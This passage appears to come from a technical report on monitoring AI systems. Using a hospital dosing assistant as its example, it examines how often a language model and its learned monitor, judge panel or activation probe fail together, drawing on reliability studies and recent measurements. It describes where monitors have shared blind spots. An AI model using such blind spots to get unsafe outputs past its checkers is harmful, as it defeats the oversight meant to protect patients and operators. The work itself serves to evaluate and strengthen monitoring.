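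Even a perfect probe of this kind would be little help to the hospital. *Telling FIBS* points out that its probes can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. If an assistant mistakes a patient's weight and suggests a wrong dose that it believes is right, there is no deception for the probe to detect.

### Does a monitor only move the burden?

Some engineers object to relying so heavily on monitors. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people with experience of critical systems that use machine learning, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries. Safety standards gave them little guidance on learned models, so developers often made the safety case depend on a conventional monitor. An interviewee who worked on sensors and perception complained that "the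 safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", when it ought to come from the two together. Another said that checking every detection a second time lowered the performance of the whole system.

The objection concerned monitors without machine learning. It is more serious for a learned monitor, because engineers cannot verify either the monitor or the AI system it monitors by conventional methods.

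Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor. Suppose the hospital accepts unsafe doses on no more than one query in a thousand. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of queries, the monitor has to catch 98% of the errors. If the assistant is wrong on 1%, catching 90% is enough, and the monitor can use a higher threshold that blocks fewer safe doses. But the developers then have to prove the 1% error rate, which may mean new requirements for the assistant's training data. The calculation also assumes that improving the assistant doesn't change the monitor's coverage, but it might.

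The usual argument that a monitor is simpler than the system it checks is weaker for a learned monitor. Judging a proposed dose may be easier than choosing one, but the supplier has to demonstrate that. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* also supports a separate monitor because a different team, including safety specialists, can build it, which makes shared blind spots less likely. That depends on the two teams working differently, and they may well have started from the same language model or the same prescriptions.

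This only partly answers the objection. A monitor takes on some of the burden, but the hospital now has two models to test instead of one. The monitor is worthwhile if it catches errors that would be harder to remove from the assistant, and the hospital can find that out only by measuring those errors.

### What the supplier's test leaves open

A supplier can establish a good deal about a monitor without access to the hospital's assistant. It can report the monitor's delay, its false alarm rate on routine and unusual prescriptions, and the share of unsafe doses it catches in a documented collection. It can repeat the test on hospitals and drugs left out of the training data. These results are enough to reject a bad monitor before anyone pays to test it together with the assistant.

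Results from testing the monitor on its own do not include its coverage of this assistant's failures, which the hospital needs. In their paper on metrics, Guerin and colleagues warn that their measures are valid only for one model in one setting, and that results elsewhere may differ.

Suppose half of the unsafe doses in the supplier's collection have a misplaced decimal point, and the other half ignore kidney disease. The monitor catches all of the first kind and 90% of the second, which gives the advertised 95%. If all of the assistant's unsafe doses ignore kidney disease, the monitor will miss 10% of them, twice the advertised rate. If the supplier reports the monitor's catch rate for each kind of error, the hospital can correct for the difference in the mix. But the assistant's kidney errors may also be subtler than those in the collection, and the hospital won't know until it runs the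 monitor on them.

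## Calculating how often system and tool fail together

Multiplying the assistant's 1% rate of unsafe doses by the monitor's 5% miss rate gives a joint failure rate of 0.05%, or 50 queries in every 100,000. The true number could be between 0 and 1,000, depending on how often the monitor's blind spots coincide with the assistant's mistakes.

### The joint failure formula

Let p₁ be the chance that the assistant gives an unsafe dose on a randomly chosen query, and let p₂ be the chance that the monitor would pass an unsafe dose on such a query. Most of the assistant's answers contain no unsafe dose, so to measure p₂ a tester would have to attach one to every query in a sample and count how many the monitor passed. Suppose for now that the supplier's 5% is a fair estimate of p₂.

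Next, score each query twice. F is 1 if the assistant fails on the query and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the monitor would pass an unsafe dose there and 0 otherwise. The product F × M is 1 only if both go wrong, so its average over all queries is the joint failure rate. The average of a product always equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to be high together. Since F and M have averages p₁ and p₂,

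joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of F and M.

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of F and M. F is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its variance is p₁ − p₁², or p₁(1 − p₁). The standard deviation is the square root of that. The same reasoning applies to M, which gives

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the hospital, the two square roots are about 0.0995 and 0.218, and their product is 0.0217. If ρ is 0.3, the second term adds 0.65 percentage points, which raises the joint failure rate from the 0.05% expected under independence to about 0.70%, fourteen times as high. The monitor then catches about 30% of the assistant's real failures instead of 95%.

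| ρ | Joint failures per 100,000 queries | Share of unsafe doses the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 72 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 158 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 267 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 484 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 701 | 30% |
| 0.438 | 1,000 | 0% |

When the system and the tool both fail rarely, chance alone produces very few joint failures, so even a correlation of 0.3 between their failures adds more than chance produces. The hospital's safety case claims that unsafe doses reach doctors on fewer than one query in a thousand, which is true only if the correlation, ρ, is below about 0.023.

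The table stops at ρ = 0.438 because a joint failure needs both models to fail, so the joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, written min(p₁, p₂). Here that maximum is 1%, and at that rate the monitor catches none of the system's failures. The minimum is zero, reached when ρ is about −0.023. Compared with independence, the hospital would have 50 fewer joint failures per 100,000 queries at the minimum rate and 950 more at the maximum.

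These limits depend on p₁ and p₂, so a certifier cannot carry a value of ρ over from one system to another. If a new version of the assistant failed on only 0.1% of queries, ρ could not exceed 0.14 with the same monitor, and a value of 0.14 would mean that the monitor was useless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write software and others that check it, uses another measure, the coincident-failure ratio, which divides the number of joint failures by the number expected under independence. It is 1 for independent failures and about 14 for the hospital if ρ is 0.3. The paper also calls this ratio ρ, so a reader who finds "ρ = 1" in a supplier's report should check which measure it is.

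### A worst case based on the monitor's weak spots

Without evidence about overlap, a certifier can promise only the upper limit of 1%, which gives the monitor no credit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, found a way to calculate a lower limit for a nuclear reactor with two protection channels. Engineers had estimated how often the hardware in one channel would fail on each of fewer than 20 types of demand. For the software in the other channel, they had only an overall failure rate. The team therefore assumed the worst case, assigning as many of the software's failures as would fit to the type of demand on which the hardware was most likely to fail, then moving to the next most likely type, until they had accounted for the overall rate.

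The hospital could do the same if the supplier reported the monitor's misses by type of patient. Suppose one query in ten concerns a patient who takes ten or more drugs, and the monitor misses 23% of unsafe doses for these patients and 3% for everyone else. The average miss rate is still 5%. In the worst case, all the assistant's failures concern patients on many drugs, and the monitor misses 23% of them. The joint failure rate is then 0.23%, which is much lower than 1% but more than four times the figure for independent failures.

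This worst case is valid only if the two channels fail independently within each type of demand; otherwise, Bishop and colleagues warn, it is too optimistic. The assumption may be reasonable for hardware, since every demand of a type needs the same equipment. But patients on many drugs differ in ways that could cause both of the hospital's models to fail, so an assessor should treat the 0.23% as a rough guide.

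### Why the errors fall on the same cases

Some of the overlap comes from what the assistant and the monitor share. Both may have learned from the same old prescriptions. If the doctors who wrote them often forgot to lower a dose for patients with failing kidneys, both models may treat the full dose as normal. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem among human programmers, who tend to misread a requirement in the same way when they have the same training or reference books.

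A shared base model can have a similar effect even if the later training data differ. If the supplier and the assistant's developers started from the same language model, both products may have inherited a tendency to misread the same abbreviation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that in software, a builder and a checker with a common origin "share the prior that determines what counts as difficult".

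Two models that have nothing else in common can fail together if they share an input. If a nurse enters a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, the assistant calculates too large a dose, and the monitor, which reads the same record, accepts it as right for that weight. In a self-driving car, a dirty camera can impair both the driving system and the monitor.

Shared labels are the hardest to notice. Suppose the same pharmacists used an outdated guideline to label unsafe doses in both models' training data. Both models then learn the outdated rule. If those pharmacists also mark the test, they record the rule's mistakes as correct answers, and the measured joint failure rate is too low. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case in software for a satellite catalogue. Two programs meant to check each other imported the same table of status codes, so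 comparing them could not reveal errors in the codes' meanings. The developers had guessed some of those meanings wrongly from the data, and found the errors by reading the catalogue's own definitions. The hospital could do the equivalent by having a second group of pharmacists mark part of the test from current drug references, without seeing the first group's answers.

Buying the monitor from another company removes only some of these causes. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) divides the independence of a check into four kinds: model, context, criterion and responsibility. The hospital's system and its monitor could use different base models but still read the same faulty record (context) and apply the same outdated guideline (criterion). The paper argues that using a different model should not count as proof of independence unless it reduces shared errors.

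### Cases that are hard for everyone

Even if the hospital could remove every shared cause, the models would probably still fail together more often than they would by chance, because some patients are harder to treat than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed the same effect for programs that separate teams write to the same requirements.

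The difficulty of a demand, θ, is the share of all the programs teams might write for a task that would fail on that demand. Two teams that never communicate are like two random draws from this collection of programs. On a demand with difficulty θ, both programs fail with probability θ², as independence requires. But nobody knows in advance which demand will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all demands. That average equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ, which is positive unless every demand is equally hard.

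For example, suppose 10% of demands are hard, and two programs each have a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fail on the rest. Each program's overall failure rate is 1%, so multiplying the rates predicts that both fail on 0.01% of demands. But both fail on 1% of the hard demands, which is 0.1% of all demands and ten times the prediction. If the first program fails, the demand must be hard, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 1% to 10%. In the joint failure formula, ρ is only 0.09.

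The difference can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible demands, one of which occurs 99% of the time and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands, and multiplying that rate by itself gives 0.0034% for two programs failing together. The actual rate for a random pair is 0.37%, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

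Adding programs lowers the failure rate more slowly than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs would have to vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, using hypothetical difficulties under which a single program fails on about two demands in 10,000. Five would be enough with independent failures, but it took seventeen when difficulty varied between demands. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs share errors, because the chance of a shared error varies with the input. The hospital's ρ has the same problem. It averages over all patients, so it could be low even if the two models fail together on nearly every patient with a rare disease.

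### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

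The programs were individually reliable; six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. That difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 of the Virginia program's failures. Their joint failure rate therefore reached its upper limit, min(p₁, p₂), and ρ was about 0.59. The Irvine program was right more than 99.9% of the time on its own, but it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program.

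Some of the shared mistakes were easy to recognize afterwards. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics rather than the specification.

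The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and three of his former students said the programming process was casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. They also argued that their own experiment had given a different result, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

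In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA team had not tested whether its programs failed independently. Counting identical faults does not test this, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They cited a NASA study that one of the critics had helped carry out, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

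Knight and Leveson's argument about independence was stronger than their critics'. The criticism of the task's size is harder to dismiss, because both sides used small programs written by students, and nobody knew whether professionals working on a large system would share more errors or fewer. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied.

The experiment did show that combining programs helps. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 0.004%. Voting therefore cut failures about seventeenfold, though it would have cut them several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A certifier has to assess one particular assistant and monitor, so a good average for such pairs is not enough.

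### Giving the system and the monitor different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both programs come from the same collection, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) removes this assumption. If two teams use different methods, each method has its own difficulty for every demand, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>. This covariance can be negative if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

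This version suits a monitor better, because judging a dose is a different task from choosing one. Suppose half of the hospital's queries come with long patient records and half with short ones. The assistant gives an unsafe dose on 2% of the queries with long records and on none of the others, so its overall rate of unsafe doses is 1%. Each of three monitors misses 5% of unsafe doses overall.

| | Misses with long records | Misses with short records | Joint failure rate |
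|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 10% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Monitor 2 | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Monitor 3 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

On paper, the three monitors look the same. Monitor 2 shows that multiplying the failure rates is correct if difficulty is constant for at least one of the two models. Monitor 3's serious weakness does no harm as long as the assistant never fails on short records. If a later version did, the hospital would have joint failures even though nobody had changed the monitor.

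Suppliers can try to produce something like monitor 3 by training a monitor on the assistant's own mistakes or by giving it information that the assistant lacks. But using different methods does not guarantee a negative covariance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies the same mathematics to a builder and its checker, and shows that the covariance cannot be negative if a single kind of difficulty makes both more likely to fail. An incomplete medical record probably creates this kind of difficulty, because it makes a dose harder both to choose and to check. A supplier who claims that the assistant and monitor fail together less often than independence would predict should therefore provide the measurements.

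### Pairing a complex channel with a very simple one

A third approach is to make the second channel so simple that it may have no faults. It comes from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was error-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) asked what an assessor could conclude about the pair if the secondary system might be perfect, meaning it would never fail dangerously however long it ran.

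Let p<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand. Let p<sub>B</sub> be the chance that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Unlike a miss rate, p<sub>B</sub> does not measure how often B fails, because a channel counts as imperfect whether it fails on one demand in a million or on half of them.

The argument then takes three steps. If B is perfect, the pair never fails, so a joint failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The last step is to find the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about B, so learning of it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand. The two chances can therefore be multiplied:

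joint failure rate ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

Hard demands no longer cause trouble, because the second step has already assumed the worst possible overlap. The assessor doesn't need to know ρ.

Some faults could still make both channels fail, such as a mistake in the safety requirements or a broken part that both rely on. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance, C, for these. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the chance that B is imperfect is 1 in 100. Multiplying the figures for A and B gives another 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 2 in 100,000. Half of this risk comes from the common faults, and making B even simpler would not reduce that half.

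Assessors never know p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) presents a method for handling this, which Littlewood and Rushby sum up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that p<sub>A</sub> is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for p<sub>B</sub>, can be at least 85% sure that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million.

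### Whether a learned monitor could qualify

The hospital's monitor fails the first test because it missed 5% of the unsafe doses in its supplier's collection. It is therefore certainly imperfect, and p<sub>B</sub> is 1. The bound is then 1% × 1 = 1%, the assistant's own failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure in the final assessment invalidates a claim of perfection, and every learned monitor with a published miss rate has already failed many times. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise restricts the product bound to special cases where the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

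By the calculation in Littlewood and colleagues' review, if a better monitor caught about 4,600 unsafe doses in a row, the assessor could be 99% confident that its miss rate was below 1 in 1,000, provided that the test resembled real use. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 46,000. Even then, the assessor could not multiply the miss rate by the assistant's failure rate without knowing how much the two systems' failures overlap. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly concludes that, at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

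A strong claim that a channel is perfect normally rests on a formal specification and a proof that the channel meets it. In principle, engineers might prove something about a very small neural network with a narrow task. But they would first need an exact statement of what the network must never let through, and nobody has one for "unsafe dose". With such a statement, they could usually program the check directly or use existing methods to generate a provably correct monitor from it. Training is most useful where no complete specification exists, and without one a claim of perfection has no defined meaning.

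A learned monitor may still prevent many more failures than a simple one, but the certifier has to measure its coverage on the assistant's own failures rather than infer it from the monitor's design. Aviation has stricter requirements for monitors. Under guidelines that Littlewood and Rushby cite, developers can build a system for the most critical level, A, by combining a main channel developed to level C with a monitor developed to level A. The monitor therefore needs stronger evidence than the main channel, and developers can seldom provide that evidence for a learned monitor.

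### A fixed dose limit as a backstop

For channel B, the hospital could use the table of maximum doses that engineers could verify in an afternoon. It would run after the learned monitor and block any dose above the limit for that drug. Some heart pacemakers have a similar arrangement, with a hardware-only "safety core" behind a more complex software system.

Suppose 400 of the assistant's 1,000 unsafe doses per 100,000 queries exceed the limit. The assessor puts the chance of any fault in the backstop, including a wrong entry in the table, at 1 in 100, the cautious end of the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. The assessor also allows one failure per 100,000 queries for common faults, such as software that sends the wrong drug name to every check. At most 5 of these doses (400 × 0.01 + 1) are then expected to reach a doctor. This is an average over the assessor's uncertainty.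 Most probably the backstop stops nearly all of them, but there is a small chance that it has a fault and lets many through.

The other 600 unsafe doses are below the limit and wrong only for the particular patient, so the backstop cannot catch them. Without evidence about overlap, the hospital must assume that the learned monitor misses them all. Even so, the worst case falls from 1,000 to 605 per 100,000, without any assumption about ρ. The backstop also stops many of the most dangerous errors, because a misplaced decimal point often produces a dose far above any limit.

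The assessor can also give the learned monitor credit by treating it and the assistant together as the complex channel and measuring how often a dose above the limit gets past both. If a joint test shows that this happens on 100 queries in 100,000 instead of 400, the bound falls from 5 to 2. This measurement already includes any overlap between the two models' failures.

A backstop can lose these advantages if it depends on the system it checks. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but another computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The hospital would make the same mistake if it let the learned monitor cancel the backstop's alarm whenever the monitor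 scored a dose as safe.

The limit can also be wrong for the situation. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, which a monitor was designed to treat as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset. The monitor worked as specified, so proving its software correct would not have revealed the problem.

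In the hospital, the equivalent is a cancer patient who needs more morphine than the table allows. The backstop should therefore send the dose to a pharmacist who can approve it, and the limits should be high enough that correct doses rarely exceed them. Raising the limits leaves more unsafe doses below them, where only the learned monitor can catch them. The monitor will catch fewer if it shares many errors with the assistant, which can happen when both are language models.

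## Measuring the errors that language models share with their checkers

Counting how often two models agree does not show whether they share mistakes. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81% of them by chance, so they agree at least that often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure that corrects for this. It applies to multiple-choice questions, and an assessor can calculate it in three steps.

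1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and add up the results for all the options. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Calculate how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree, assuming that they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.
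3. Subtract this chance agreement from the observed agreement, and divide the result by 1 minus the chance agreement.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. Unrelated models would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would agree by chance on 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means they always give the same answer.

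Unlike the ρ in the joint failure formula, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. That suits a monitor that works out its own dose and compares it with the assistant's, since two different wrong doses would still reveal a problem. But the hospital's monitor only judges whether a dose is safe. Whenever it misses an unsafe dose, the dose goes through, so the assessor needs ρ.

To estimate ρ, the assessor could take 1,000 doses that pharmacists have marked unsafe and ask both models whether each one is safe. The results might look like this.

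| | Monitor rejects the dose | Monitor accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant rejects the dose | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Assistant accepts it | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The assistant accepts 10% of the 1,000 unsafe doses and the monitor accepts 8%. If their errors were independent, they would have about eight accepted doses in common, but they have 40. The correlation between their errors is (0.040 − 0.008)/(0.300 × 0.271), or 0.39. The monitor rejects 92% of all the unsafe doses but only 60% of those the assistant accepts.

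### What the first large studies found

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models give higher marks to models like themselves. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

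Some of this effect comes from accuracy, because a model that is often right will resemble a good judge. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, though, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

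In the same paper, Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause remains unclear.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models tested on another set, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. The random baseline is a little too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. CAPA has the same weakness.

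Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. Accuracy also affected agreement, and on the first set it had a larger effect than the company. Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no published connection between the two. A hospital that buys its monitor from a different company may therefore get a model that is nearly the same as the one inside its assistant.

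### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A hospital might try to solve the problem by having several monitors vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such a panel gains. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs of judges.

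A formula from survey statistics converts this average into a number of independent votes. If k judges make independent errors, averaging their verdicts divides the variance of the error by k. If their errors have an average correlation φ, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k of a single judge's. The number of independent judges that would do equally well is therefore

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

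For Kohli's panel, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. Adding more similar judges cannot raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

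The items came from a collection chosen to study human disagreement, so the judges may sometimes have had a defensible answer that most people did not share. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. That estimate is rougher than the figures for the models because it draws labels from the annotators' pooled answers, as if they were all interchangeable.

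A panel with few effective votes can be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations with different model families and prompts amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, whereas Kohli's best judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others.

A hospital would probably block a dose if any monitor flags it, rather than take a majority vote, because this is safer. An unsafe dose then gets through only if every monitor misses it. The average correlation between the errors of two monitors does not determine how often that happens. Suppose three monitors each miss 20 of 100 unsafe doses, and each pair has ten misses in common, which fixes the pairwise correlations. If every pair shares the same ten, all three monitors miss them and ten unsafe doses get through.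 If each pair shares a different ten, every unsafe dose is caught by at least one monitor.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures its effect on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the 17, since every model would appear to fail on such a problem. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. An assessor who wants to give credit for several monitors should therefore count the doses that all of them miss, and will need a large test to do so.

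### Text answers and activation probes

A hospital could also choose a monitor that reads the assistant's activations, hoping it would make different mistakes from one that reads text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether readings of activations share fewer errors. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, whose subjects included simple facts, popular misconceptions and the sentiment of film reviews. Pairing the models within each dataset gave 498 combinations.

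For each claim, the team asked each model "Is this claim true?" and took two readings. The text answer was the probability the model gave to "Yes". The probe was a linear classifier the team trained on the model's final-layer activations for claims with known labels. They defined *false agreement* as the share of false claims that both readings in a pair classify as true.

With the usual threshold, both text answers in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models said yes too readily. To compare text answers with probes more fairly, the team adjusted the threshold until each model's text answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. They then used the joint failure formula to split this false agreement into two parts.

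| | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| False agreement added by the correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total false agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Probes lowered false agreement by 4.2 percentage points. Of these, 3.9 points came from a fall in the product of the two readers' error rates (the first row of the table), because the probes were wrong less often and so their errors coincided less often by chance. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers. The table shows results for mass-mean probes, which classify a claim by the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. With logistic regression probes, false agreement fell from 14.5% to 8.8%, and the part added by the correlation rose slightly.

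The team trained the probes on labelled claims but used the text answers without any training, which gave the probes an advantage. The comparison is fair to a buyer choosing between the two products, but it doesn't show that activations contain better information. The benefit varied by dataset. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2%. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the mass-mean probes did slightly worse than the text answers. A hospital should therefore judge a probe by its measured errors and give it no extra credit for reading activations.

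### Choosing a checker from another model family

Five sets of measurements show that models from different families make less correlated errors, but the difference is often small.

| | Average correlation within families | Average correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
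| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different model families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, down from 2.18, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

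Gorbett and colleagues found that the lower correlation in pairs from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With mass-mean probes, the false agreement rate was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With logistic probes, the rate rose from 8.4% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, even though the correlation was 0.42 for the former and 0.35 for the latter.

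Part of the explanation is that two of the five families had only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and appear only in pairs from different families. Without them, the part of false agreement that comes from correlation, measured with mass-mean probes, is 4.9% for pairs from the same family and 3.8% for pairs from different families. The part expected from independent errors is 4.9% and 5.1%, respectively. Using models from different families therefore reduces false agreement by about one percentage point with mass-mean probes, and there is no reduction with logistic probes. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer can infer very little about a particular pair from the models' families.

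Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation can increase false agreement. On the dataset of simple facts, the least correlated pair falsely agreed on 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. The least correlated models were weaker, and their extra errors added more chance overlap than the lower correlation removed.

This result does not apply directly to the hospital. The probes were wrong on about a fifth of the false claims, so many of their errors overlapped by chance alone. The hospital's assistant fails far less often, so most of its joint failures with the monitor are due to correlation, and using a different model family could help more than it did in the experiment.

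### A check that needs no labels

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, and labelling doses takes pharmacists' time. Gorbett and colleagues devised a check that finds some shared errors without labels. It uses pairs of opposite statements, exactly one of which must be true.

1. Write each claim together with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72.
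2. Ask each model about the two statements separately.
3. Find the pairs on which a model accepts both statements. It must be wrong about one of them, even if the assessor doesn't know which.
4. Count the pairs on which both models accept both statements. Both models have then accepted the same false statement, so each of these pairs contains a certain shared error.

In the team's example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true statement. The check finds these six, which proves that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%, though the actual rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, the models accept the false statement and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so without labels they look like two correct answers.

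No similar method gives a useful upper limit on the rate of shared errors. Without labels, any statement that both models accept could be false, so the only guaranteed limit is the rate at which they agree, which is usually high.

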